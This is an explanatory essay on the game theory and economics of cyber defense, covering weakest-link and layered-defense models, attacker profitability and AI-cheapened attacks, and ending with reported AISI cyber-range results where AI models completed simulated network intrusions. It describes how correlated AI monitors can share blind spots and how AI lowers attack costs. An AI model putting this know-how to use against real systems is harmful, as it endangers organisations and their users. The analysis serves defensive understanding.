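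A planner would tell one defender to make no effort and keep backups, and tell the other 99 to make barely any effort. The group would pay slightly over 50 in total, compared with 5,000 when the defenders choose separately. The chosen defender is worse off than the others unless they compensate it, so Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a honeypot in its place, which is a decoy computer that defenders set up for attackers to break into. It draws attention away from valuable machines and lets the defenders study the attackers' methods.

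The decoy works this well only because the attacker in the model takes the easiest target and stops there. A ransomware gang that can attack 100 firms almost as easily as one has no reason to stop at the decoy.

In a second version of the game, protection can also defeat the attack on the least protected defender. If full protection again costs 20, everyone buys it and no attack succeeds. Protecting 100 defenders then costs 2,000, still far more than a decoy with backups. The planner would protect everyone only if bN were less than c, which here means a group of two. So central control can reduce spending on protection, although it increases that spending under total effort.

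The result doesn't depend on this particular set-up. In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) model an attacker who sees how well each target is protected and then strikes one. In their simplest case, each defender has one target. Suppose losing it costs 200 and protecting it costs 20. Any defender who protects slightly less than the others is certain to be attacked, so all of them protect fully. With 100 defenders, they spend 2,000 in total to prevent one loss of 200. The waste in this case grows in proportion to the number of defenders. In their more general version, where an attack can still do some harm to a protected target, the waste no longer grows without limit.

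Whether protection moves an attack or prevents it can depend on whether the attacker can see the protection. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) describe a burglar choosing among ten identical houses. If one puts up an alarm sign, the risk to each of the other nine rises from 10% to 11%. A hidden alarm connected to the police doesn't send the burglar next door, and it may discourage burglary in the whole neighborhood. They cite research finding that LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars, had a benefit to society of as much as 15 times its cost in high-crime areas. Owners got less than a tenth of that benefit, so too few people bought it.

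In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) argues that firms facing AI-equipped attackers both overspend on private defenses that redirect attacks to others and underspend on sharing signs of attack, which would help everyone. He derives his formal results for one defender and one attacker, so his claim about a whole population of firms is an economic argument rather than a theorem.

### Two firms that can infect each other

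Displacement assumes that an attack on one firm doesn't spread to others. Kunreuther and Heal's main model covers risks that do spread. Their leading example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags for bombs. Screening stops a bomb that a passenger checks in with that airline, but bags also arrive from other airlines, and there is no time to inspect them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came this way, in a bag checked in at Malta.

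The software equivalent is a compromise that arrives through a supplier. Bono notes that in a case like SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised product exposed its customers, the compromise spreads automatically from supplier to customer.

Two identical firms each decide whether to invest in security at a cost c (here the price of protection, not of backups). A firm that doesn't invest has a probability p of suffering a loss L that starts on its own property, and investing removes that risk completely. If the other firm hasn't invested, it also passes on a loss with probability q, whether or not the first firm has invested. Being hit a second time does no further damage.

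The table gives each firm's expected cost in Kunreuther and Heal's example, where p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185.

| | B invests | B doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A: c = 185; B: c = 185 | A: c + qL = 285; B: pL = 200 |
| **A doesn't invest** | A: pL = 200; B: c + qL = 285 | Each: pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If B invests, A should invest as long as c is below pL, which is 200. If B doesn't invest, A compares the two entries in the right-hand column. Investing is cheaper if:

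c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

Subtracting qL from both sides leaves c < pL − pqL, or:

c < pL(1 − q)

The threshold is lower because protection is wasted whenever the loss would have come from B anyway, which happens with probability q. In the example, the threshold falls from 200 to 180.

The cost of 185 lies between the two thresholds, so a firm invests only if it expects its neighbor to. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which both firms invest, which costs each 185, and another in which neither does, which costs each 280. If c is between 200 and 280, both firms would still be better off if both invested, but each prefers not to, even when the other does. A promise from the neighbor to invest is enough to get a firm to invest at 185, but at 250 it would take a payment or a penalty.

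With only two firms, the range in which expectations matter is narrow, from 180 to 200. It stays narrow for airlines because a bomb explodes only once, so an extra airline can also draw a dangerous bag away from the others. A compromised computer can infect every other machine on its network. With n computers, the threshold for investing when no one else does is:

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With the same values, this threshold is 77 for ten computers and about 1 for fifty. If all the others invest, the threshold is still 200. So on a network of fifty, any cost between about 1 and 200 allows both equilibria, and an owner's decision depends almost entirely on what the owner expects others to do. In this respect, Kunreuther and Heal's network comes close to a weakest-link game, even though each infection has only a 10% chance of spreading.

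### How a few firms can tip the rest

When both equilibria exist, persuading a few firms to invest in security may be enough to get the rest to invest. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, call this tipping. In their example, there are three airlines, and a bomb explosion causes a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of a bomb from their own check-in exploding on their own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to each of the other airlines. For airline 3, these chances are 20% and 30%. Security costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

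If nobody invests, security is worth 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 to airline 1, because it helps only if no bomb arrives from airlines 2 and 3. This is less than the 85 that security costs, so airline 1 doesn't invest, and neither does airline 2. Once airline 3 invests, the factor of 0.7 disappears and security is worth 90 to each of the other two, so both invest without further pressure. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, and airline 3's fall from 352 to 200.

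Security is worth 162 to airline 3 when neither of the others invests, so a subsidy of slightly more than 38 would persuade it to invest. Subsidizing all three airlines in the same way would take 82. Airlines 1 and 2 could easily pay the 38 themselves. Investment can also spread one airline at a time. If airline 2's security cost 95 instead of 85, airline 2 would invest only after airline 1 had followed airline 3.

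Heal and Kunreuther show that, under some symmetry assumptions, the firms that put the most risk on others form the smallest group whose investment in security would lead the rest to invest. This group is also the cheapest to persuade. In cyber defense, this would suggest starting with a supplier of widely used software, even if other firms are worse protected.

Tipping depends on two conditions that may not hold for cyberattacks. One is that a second loss adds little to the first. This fits a plane, which can explode only once, better than a company, which can suffer a data theft and then a ransomware attack months later. If losses add up, a firm's own security saves it pL whatever its neighbors do, so their choices give it no new reason to invest.

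The other condition is that a firm's security doesn't stop attacks that arrive through its neighbors. El Al screened transferred bags, which gave it complete protection. If security worked this way in the two-firm example, it would be worth 280 to a firm with an unprotected neighbor and 200 to one with a protected neighbor. A neighbor's lack of protection would then give a firm more reason to buy its own, and there would be no tipping. An AI defender that checks everything a firm receives from its partners would be closer to El Al's screening, while one that guards only against direct attacks would leave the firm in the tipping game.

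Displacement can help tip firms into investing. Heal and Kunreuther point out that as more airlines invest, terrorists are more likely to choose one that hasn't, which gives the remaining airlines another reason to invest. But displacement can also cause overspending. Ignoring the infections they would spare others leads firms to spend too little on security, while ignoring the attacks they send elsewhere leads them to spend too much.

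Lou and colleagues simulated both effects on networks that included real power grids. When the targets were weakly connected, dividing them among more defenders led to more overspending. When the targets were strongly connected, a moderate number of defenders spent far too little, but dividing the targets among many more defenders could bring the outcome close to the optimum. Presumably the overspending and underspending roughly canceled out, and policymakers could not count on that happening.

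### Identical defenders and a fixed rate of attack

Most of these results assume that defenders have the same costs and losses, but differences between defenders can help. In their five-environments paper, Grossklags and colleagues find that in a two-player total-effort game, a player who finds backups very expensive will choose protection, which can lead the other player to do the same. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang warn in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* that differences can also make security spending much more sensitive to the size of the network. Later models put a few expert defenders among many naive ones.

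The assumption of one shared level of protection matters more for AI defenders. In the total-effort game, a defender's effort helps it only by raising the group average, so the benefit to the defender is almost nothing in a large group. But an AI system that monitors one firm's accounts mainly protects that firm. If a tenth of the expected loss of 200 depended only on the firm's own effort, protecting itself would save the firm at least 20, the full cost of protection, however many other firms there were.

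The models also assume a fixed probability of attack, although attackers respond to what they can gain. In Fultz and Grossklags's model, an attacker chooses how many defenders to attack, risks being caught each time, and pays at most one fine. If the chance of being caught is 1% per attack, attacking 100 firms instead of one multiplies the possible gain by 100 but the expected fine by only 63. When all defenders have the same level of protection, the attacker therefore attacks either all of them or none. Their model leaves out the cost of finding targets, and other models give the attacker a limited budget to divide among targets.

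The effect of more frequent attacks depends on the game. Suppose cheap AI raises the chance of an attack in the earlier example from 20% to 80%, while protection still costs 20 and backups 50. Under total effort, protection is now worthwhile in groups of up to 39 defenders instead of nine. Under weakest link, the expected loss from another defender's lapse is four times as large. If each defender still has a 1% chance of doing nothing, the largest group in which protection beats backups shrinks from 17 members to four.

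## How much does an attacker gain by choosing where to strike?

In most of the games so far, attacks arrive at a fixed rate and the main problem is that defenders free ride on one another. An attacker who chooses the target causes trouble even for a single defender who controls everything. How much trouble depends on the layout of the defenses. Each extra entry point helps the attacker if any one of them is enough to get in, while each extra layer helps the defender if the attacker has to get past them all.

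### One defender with many entry points

One way to measure the attacker's advantage is with the General Lotto game, a variant of Colonel Blotto, which is a game about dividing troops among battlefields that the mathematician Émile Borel first studied in 1921. In the weakest-link version, a defender with a budget of X and an attacker with a budget of Y each spread their resources over n points. Whoever puts more on a point wins it, and ties go to the defender. The defender must win every point to succeed. Either side can use more resources on some occasions and fewer on others, as long as it stays within its budget on average.

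Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, give the defender's chance of success when both sides play as well as they can. It depends on a single number, a = nY/X:

- If a is at most 1, the defender succeeds with probability 1 − a/2.
- If a is more than 1, the defender succeeds with probability 1/(2a).

Suppose a firm has ten entry points and a budget of 100, and an attacker has a budget of 10. Then a = 10 × 10/100 = 1, so the firm keeps the attacker out only half the time, despite having ten times the resources. If the attacker's budget doubles to 20, a rises to 2 and the firm's chance falls to 0.25. If the budget stayed at 10 but AI made attacks ten times cheaper, the chance would fall to 0.05. If the firm's own costs also fell by the same factor, its chance would return to 0.5.

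The firm should draw a random number between 0 and 20 and put that amount on all ten points. If it always put exactly 10 on every point, it couldn't reach even 0.5, because an attacker could put just over 10 on any one of them and win nearly every time. Against the random defense, an attacker who puts 10 on one point wins half the time, and one who puts 5 there wins a quarter of the time, so each unit of attack adds the same chance of winning. Attacking a second point as well is a waste, because all the points are equally strong and only the bigger attack matters. The attacker's best strategy is to pick one point at random and put everything there.

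Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare the weakest-link game with an ordinary Lotto game, in which each side tries to win as many points as it can. In the ordinary game, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget wins 95% of equally valuable points on average, however many there are. In the weakest-link game, where the attacker needs only one of n points, the defender does as badly as if the attacker had n times its actual budget. Needing only one of ten points therefore helps an attacker as much as having ten times the budget.

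A firm that adds entry points must therefore spend more to stay as safe. Going from 10 to 20 entry points on the same budget cuts its chance of staying safe from 0.5 to 0.25, just as doubling the attacker's budget did. To be 90% safe, a firm with 10 entry points needs 50 times the attacker's budget, and a firm with 20 needs 100 times. According to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), each AI agent, automated workflow and connection between programs that a company adds is a possible new entry point. An AI defender that can log in to a firm's systems would presumably count as one.

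Attackers' tendency to strike a single target depends partly on the rule that whoever commits more resources to a target always wins it. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) note in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that if more resources only improve the odds of winning a target, theory predicts that attackers will spread their resources over all of them. In an experiment they ran with Sheremeta, attackers struck one random target more than 80% of the time when the side with more resources always won. When more resources only improved the odds, attackers still did so almost 45% of the time, and attacked every target less than 30% of the time. So people seem to concentrate their attacks even when theory predicts that they will spread them.

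### One defense against several kinds of attack

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn treat the n points as kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, instead of places, and let one defensive resource work against more than one kind. In this version, a is the attacker's resources for each kind of attack divided by the defense against that kind, summed over all kinds.

In their numerical example, the attacker has 3 units for one kind of attack, say phishing, and 1 for another, say malware. Suppose a firm has 2 units of a specialist phishing filter and 8 units of general monitoring. If the monitoring worked only against malware, *a* would be 3/2 + 1/8 = 1.625, and the firm would succeed 31% of the time. Now suppose, as in their example, that the monitoring also works against phishing, at 80% of its strength against malware. The firm should then move about 55% of the monitoring to phishing, which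 raises its chance of success to 59% on the same budget.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn find that this flexibility helps most when specialist resources are scarce. If the firm had 8 units of the phishing filter and only 2 of monitoring, it would do best to use all the monitoring against malware, and would gain nothing from being able to move it. They prove their formula for two kinds of attack. In a numerical test with five kinds, their upper and lower limits on the defender's chance were practically identical.

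This is encouraging for AI defenders, which can plausibly switch from reading emails to inspecting programs. But the attacker in the model has separate resources for each kind of attack and can't move them from one kind to another. A general-purpose AI system would let an attacker switch too, and Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn leave that case to future work.

### Why a few more layers can offset many more attacks

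Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, comes to a much more hopeful conclusion by studying layers. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, supposes that an attacker must get past n layers, each of which fails with probability p. A single attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. If there are N independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

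1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, one attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Adding three more layers cuts that chance to 0.1%, so doubling the layers offsets a thousandfold increase in attempts. The layers' failure rates multiply, while the chances from separate attempts roughly add up. For N attempts against n layers that each fail with probability p, the overall risk is about N × pⁿ as long as it is small. Ten times as many attempts then make a breach about ten times as likely, and one more 10% layer makes it ten times less likely.

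Each added layer offsets fewer extra attempts when the layers are weaker. In one of Lohn's illustrations, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten layers keep the risk from five attempts to about 0.1%. Each additional layer then offsets only a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, so offsetting a millionfold increase takes 17 more layers. By the same arithmetic, the defender is worse off if AI makes attempts better as well as more numerous. If p, the chance that a layer fails, rises from 10% to 20% in the six-layer example, the risk from 1,000 attempts rises from 0.1% to 6%.

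More attempts help an attacker only if they differ. When a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) repeats one trick against the same firm, a defense that stops it once will typically stop it every time. Lohn expects AI to make attempts more varied.

He also considers defenses whose layers only need to slow attackers down until someone catches them. Here the relative speed of the two sides matters more than the number of attacks. Suppose an attacker takes as long to break a layer as the defender takes, on average, to notice the attack. By his formula, the defender then needs 21 layers to keep the risk that any of a million attacks succeeds to 0.1%, and 35 layers for a trillion attacks. If attackers become twice as fast while defenders stay the same, the defender needs 42 layers for a million attacks. If both sides speed up equally, each attack is no more likely to succeed,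 but attackers can launch more of them in the same time.

### Attackers who learn

A persistent attacker doesn't have to start again after each failure. In the extreme case, the attacker fails once at each layer, learns how to beat it and gets through on the second try, so n layers take only 2n attempts. In Lohn's fuller version, each attempt on a layer breaks it with probability p, and a broken layer stays broken for that attacker. But each attempt has a probability d of being detected, after which the defender expels the attacker and repairs everything.

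In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers each face 15 layers of defense. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of being detected. An attacker fails 19 times per layer on average, or 285 times in all. The chance that all 285 failures go undetected is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is just under 5%. Lohn calculates that doubling either the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in 100 million.

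This calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Some attackers will be lucky and need far fewer than 285 attempts, and they are the ones most likely to escape notice. Allowing for luck, an attacker's chance of breaking one layer before detection is:

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.05/0.0975 ≈ 0.51

The chance of getting through all 15 is then about one in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, at least one breach is 99% likely.

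The firm needs 22 layers to get the risk back under 5%. The main idea still holds, because four more layers are then enough to offset ten times as many attackers. But better attackers are much harder to withstand than more attackers. If AI halves the number of attempts needed to get through each layer, from 20 to 10, the firm needs 39 layers.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival gangs, but less so for one gang running thousands of AI agents. But he also leaves out a benefit to the defender: a patch made in response to one attacker also stops any others who had found the same hole.

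### Entry points and layers together

n is the number of entry points in the Lotto game and the number of layers in Lohn's model. Entry points side by side form a weakest link, while layers in sequence form a best-shot defense. Most real systems have both, like Hoepman's house with its locks and alarm.

The table shows a firm with ten entry points, where each layer fails independently 10% of the time. The attacker tries every entry point once.

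| Layout | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| One layer behind every entry point | 65% |
| Three layers behind every entry point | 1% |
| Three layers behind nine entry points, one behind the tenth | 11% |

Layered defenses work well for a system with many entry points, but only if the layers cover every entry point. A single forgotten remote-access account that bypasses two of the three layers makes a breach about eleven times as likely.

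Kovenock and Roberson analyze networks that combine both structures. The attacker wins by taking any one entry point, but has to beat every layer protecting it. They calculate the defender's exposure by adding 1/n for each entry point with n layers. Ten entry points have a total exposure of 10 with one layer each, and 2 (10 × 1/5) with five layers each.

Each side in their model decides how much to spend, based on what winning is worth to it. Suppose keeping the attacker out is worth four times as much to the firm as getting in is worth to the attacker. Their equilibrium depends on this ratio divided by the exposure:

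- With an exposure of 10, the result is 0.4. The attacker always attacks, and the firm does best to give up and spend nothing 60% of the time.
- With an exposure of 2, the result is 2. The attacker stays away half the time.

If nine entry points have five layers of defense and the tenth has one, the attacker strikes the tenth 25% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Most attacks would still hit the strong entry points, even though the weak one is five times as likely to be struck as any other.

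In Kovenock and Roberson's model, five layers cut exposure to a fifth, a much smaller gain than the exponential one in Lohn's model. Whoever spends more on a layer is certain to win it, so the attacker has to spend on all five, while the defender picks one at random to strengthen. In Lohn's model, each layer is another chance for the attacker to fail. Layers therefore help most when attackers can't guarantee success by spending more, and a more capable AI model could bring attackers closer to that guarantee.

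The defender's goal matters too. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who needs to keep at least one route open between a sender and a receiver. Every point on that route has to hold, but adding routes helps because the defender needs only one. A company could therefore be in a weakest-link game when it tries to keep intruders out of its network and in something closer to a best-shot game when it tries to keep its website running.

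### When one flaw defeats several layers

Multiplying the failure rates of layers is correct only if they fail independently. An administrator's stolen password might open the remote-access system, turn off the monitoring and unlock the backups. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which is about the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, warns that two safety barriers can share a sensor, a power supply or a piece of software. If q_c is the probability that a shared cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates otherwise, the probability that both fail is:

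q_c + (1 − q_c) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers fail independently, each 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time. Adding a 2% chance of a shared cause that makes both fail raises that to about 3%.

The damage is worse with many layers and many attempts. In the earlier example, six layers kept the total risk across 1,000 attempts to 0.1%. Suppose each attempt also has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a credential that opens all six. The risk rises to 63%, and adding layers won't lower it if they accept the same credential.

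Often layers share only some of their weaknesses. An earlier version of Lohn's model, in *Defense in Depth* (2019), uses fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ instead of pⁿ, where f measures how much the failure of one layer raises the chance that the next one fails. If f is 1, the layers are independent. If f is 1/p, n layers stop no more attacks than one would. With p at 10% and f at 5, each layer after the first fails half the time once those before it have failed. Six layers then have a 96% chance of letting in at least one of 1,000 attempts. Adding layers still helps, but it takes 18 to match six independent ones.

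Lohn's 2019 paper also points out that similarity among attackers helps the defender. Thousands of attackers using the same AI model may all get stuck in the same places, so there could be far fewer independent attempts than attackers.

Defenders who build all their layers from similar AI models have the opposite problem. Suppose a fifth of attacks are difficult, and two AI monitors each miss half of those but catch all the rest. Each monitor misses 10% of attacks overall. If their misses were unrelated, 1% of attacks would get past both, but here both miss a quarter of the difficult attacks, or 5% of all attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general rule for a model that writes code and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how much their failures tend to fall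 on the same cases.

Ghanem argues that AI models trained on similar data will tend to share blind spots, even when they come from different companies. In a classic experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar pattern in programs written by people. The 27 programs were written independently but failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ghanem cites two 2026 replications with AI coding agents that also found many shared failures. He acknowledges that the broader idea, that models which write, defend and test software will all fail together, is still a hypothesis. He thinks defenders can recover some independence by adding different kinds of tools, such as formal proofs and rule-based analyzers, but only for the flaws those tools cover.

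AI could also make the systems under attack more alike. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that a few AI models will write much of the world's software and repeat the same patterns, including flaws, across many companies. It also suggests instructing the models to vary what they write, which would be an easy remedy. Reliance on one security product creates a similar risk, and the product can itself do damage when it fails.

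Real layers do seem to add protection. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues analyzed 1,599 malware samples they had run through 32 antivirus products, and the results suggested significant gains from using more than one product. But a firm can't work out its own gain from the products' separate detection rates. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo propose testing different products on the same attacks to count how many each added product catches that the others missed.

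Correlated flaws matter less against the strongest attackers. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found in simulations that treating the flaws in different programs as independent exaggerated the effort an attacker would need. But it made no difference against an attacker who could already exploit any flaw, because such an attacker doesn't need an exploit for one program to work on another.

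### Waiting to see which link attackers choose

So far the defender has had to prepare every entry point in advance. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Böhme and Moore let the defender wait. The defender isn't sure which link is weakest, but the attacker strikes it in each round, and the defender can then fix it. Each attack does damage but also shows the defender where to spend next on security.

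Suppose a firm has ten possible weak points, each of which costs 20 to fix. Attackers can profitably use only three of them, but the firm doesn't know which three. Fixing all ten costs 200. If the firm instead waits, loses 30 in each attack, and then fixes the weak point that was attacked, it pays 3 × (30 + 20) = 150. Waiting is cheaper, even though every fix works perfectly. Underinvestment in security can therefore be rational without any free riding on other firms. Böhme and Moore find that the right balance between early and late spending depends on how much the defender knows about coming attacks and how much of its earlier spending it can recover when it upgrades.

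Waiting makes sense only while losses are modest and the firm can repair a weak point before the next attack. If attackers strike each weak point twice before the firm fixes it, waiting costs 3 × (60 + 20) = 240, and the firm should have fixed all ten at the start. The same is true if one attack does so much damage that the firm has little left to protect.

Lohn's 2019 paper describes the same race. If a defender takes ten days to notice and repair a broken layer, and an attacker takes one day to find and break each layer, about ten layers will be broken at any time, so the defender needs more than ten. If AI cuts the attacker's time to an hour and the defender still takes ten days, about 240 layers will be broken at any time. The number also rises in proportion to the number of attackers, so Lohn considers "playing whack-a-mole" untenable for organizations that face many threats, unless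 they can greatly slow attackers and repair layers quickly.

Attackers may also learn to predict a defender who learns from attacks. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who knew exactly how a defender's learning algorithm worked. This knowledge significantly improved the attacker's performance.

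Waiting was attractive because the firm didn't know which three weak points mattered. An AI defender that attacked the firm's own systems might identify them without the losses from real attacks. If it found all three before anyone else did, fixing them would cost 60, less than half the cost of waiting even when attackers are slow.

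## Why were most people unharmed before, and does AI change that?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, observed in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that close to two billion people were online and neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction of them seemed to become victims in any year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that cyber defense is a weakest-link game, because if attackers always found and struck the weakest point, most internet users would have been harmed years ago. Herley explained the low number of victims by looking at the attackers' finances.

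### Attacking everyone has to pay

Security textbooks tend to start with one attacker who picks one victim and keeps trying until something works. A defender facing that attacker has to block every attack, because missing one is as bad as blocking none. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that this model can't describe what two billion users face. Even if there were two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for each one, so hardly anyone could have a persistent attacker to themselves.

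Criminals who want money live on their average result. Herley writes the condition for staying in business as:

E(G) − C > 0

E(G) is the average gain per attempt, including failures. C is the cost per attempt, which includes finding a victim and turning whatever the attacker gets into cash. Herley insists that C is never zero. If it were, criminals would attack every target all the time, and people would get far more spam than they do.

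Florêncio and Herley (2011) concluded in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone who attacks people en masse faces the sum of everyone's defensive efforts, not the effort of the weakest. For example, knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than those accounts are worth. The attack would lose money even though some of the users are that easy to rob.

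Much depends on how an attack's cost grows with the number of targets. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with mass phishing emails or worms. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, as when a criminal researches each person before writing to them. Most types of attack are non-scalable, because a single step that takes human effort for each target is enough to make them so.

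Everyone needs some defense against scalable attacks, because everyone receives them. But these attacks are conspicuous, since an email sent to millions of people also reaches security companies, which start blocking it, and rival criminals, who copy it. Non-scalable attacks attract less attention, but each one has to yield enough to justify the effort. Herley concluded in a 2010 paper that an attacker who works on victims one by one should target only people who have much more than average to steal and whose wealth is visible from outside. Everyone else can be careless about security and never be targeted by such an attacker.

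### A break-even example

As a hypothetical example, suppose one target in 1,000 would yield $2,000, the rest would yield nothing, and the attacker can't tell them apart. Expected income is then $2 per target. If it costs $20 for a person to tailor the attack to each target, the attacker spends $20,000 for every $2,000 of income. If software does the same work for $1, the attacker spends $1,000 for the same $2,000 and makes a profit, even though the targets' defenses are no worse.

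| Cost per target | Cost of attacking 1,000 targets | Profit on 1,000 targets | Share of worthwhile targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20,000 | −$18,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $2 | $2,000 | $0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $0.10 | $100 | $1,900 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column is the cost divided by the $2,000 gain. Herley calls the share of worthwhile targets their density, and argues that it matters more to a criminal than their number. A large country may have thousands of people worth robbing, but if each one is hidden among 100,000 others, a criminal who spends $20 per attack can't find them at a profit.

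The example also shows how careful users once protected careless ones, and how cheaper attacks remove most of that protection. Suppose the attack costs $1.50 per target, which makes it barely profitable. If a third of the vulnerable people fix the problem, income falls to $1.33 per target and the attacker gives up. The other two-thirds are safe without having done anything, like free riders in a total-effort game. But if the attack costs ten cents per target, it remains profitable until 95% of the vulnerable people have fixed the problem.

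### Which parts of the calculation AI changes

AI most obviously lowers the cost of attacking each target. People used to have to spend hours researching a company, writing convincing messages to its staff and trying one approach after another. An AI system that does this work is still, strictly speaking, running a non-scalable attack, since each new target uses more computing. But if the cost per target is low enough, attackers can afford to go after people who were previously not worth the expense.

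AI may also help attackers choose targets. Herley treats this as a screening problem. Let d be the density of worthwhile targets and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the attack to pay. The attacker needs signs that are about T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among others. In the $20 attack, T is 1 in 100 and d is 1 in 1,000, so the signs have to be ten times as common.

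Herley compares this with medical screening, where a mammogram flags about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. If a criminal had a free screening method that accurate, it would pick about 66 out of 1,000 targets. Attacking them at $20 each would cost $1,320 and bring in an expected $1,880, so the expensive attack would be profitable. If only one target in 10,000 were worthwhile, the same method would lose money, because breaking even would require it to flag worthwhile targets at 100 times the rate of others.

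Herley somewhat exaggerates how quickly finding worthwhile targets gets harder as they become rarer. In one example, a target that shows certain signs is 90% likely to be worthwhile when 1 in 100 targets is, but only 0.09% likely when 1 in 100,000 is. That calculation uses an approximation that fails at high probabilities. The full version of Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9% for the second case, which is ten times better for the attacker but still low.

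Criminals also face a catch-22, because they need many victims before they can learn what a likely victim looks like. AI gives them two ways around it. A model can read a company's public pages and judge how well the company maintains its systems, without data from a thousand earlier victims. And when an attempt costs $1, attackers have less need to predict which targets will work, because they can try them all.

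A higher success rate has the same effect as a higher density. If better attacks let the criminal rob two targets in 1,000 instead of one, income doubles to $4 per target.

Attackers also have to turn access into money, and Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore rely on money mules, people who receive a stolen transfer and send it on by a route that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the number of mules limits the business more than the number of stolen passwords does. Using AI to steal ten times as many passwords doesn't give a criminal ten times as many mules. In the example, if the attacker could turn only one success in four into cash, income would fall to 50 cents per target and even the $1 attack would lose money.

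Herley's evidence on this is over a decade old. It includes a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Ransomware gangs have since avoided the banks by making victims pay in cryptocurrency. Herley had already listed ransomware as a possible strategy, but said it works best against people without good backups.

Competition limits what attackers earn, but it does less to protect their victims. Suppose four gangs run the $1 attack against the same targets and only the first to arrive gets paid. Each gang expects 50 cents per target, so some of them will quit. Once two are left, each expects $1 per target and breaks even. The vulnerable targets still lose their $2,000.

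Defenders can also lower the density on purpose. Herley suggests creating phantom targets, such as fake online bank accounts that waste a criminal's effort. When an attempt costs $1, one fake for each real target would wipe out the profit in the example. At ten cents an attempt, it would take 19. AI should make fakes cheaper too, though they would have to fool attackers who use AI to screen them.

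### What tests of AI attackers have measured

The best public measurements of how well AI can attack a whole network come from AISI, which tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. An early range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The hardest range is Zero Energy.

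| When AISI reported it | Model | Range | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
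| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs is a small sample, and scores vary. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI evaluation. Still, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI estimated in May that the length of cyber tasks models can do alone doubles in "months, not years". The December results fit that estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored better on The Last Ones than Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, but had still failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

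Zero Energy was meant to be a serious obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security company, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

| Model | Median cost of a successful run | Median time |
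|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 15.4 hours |

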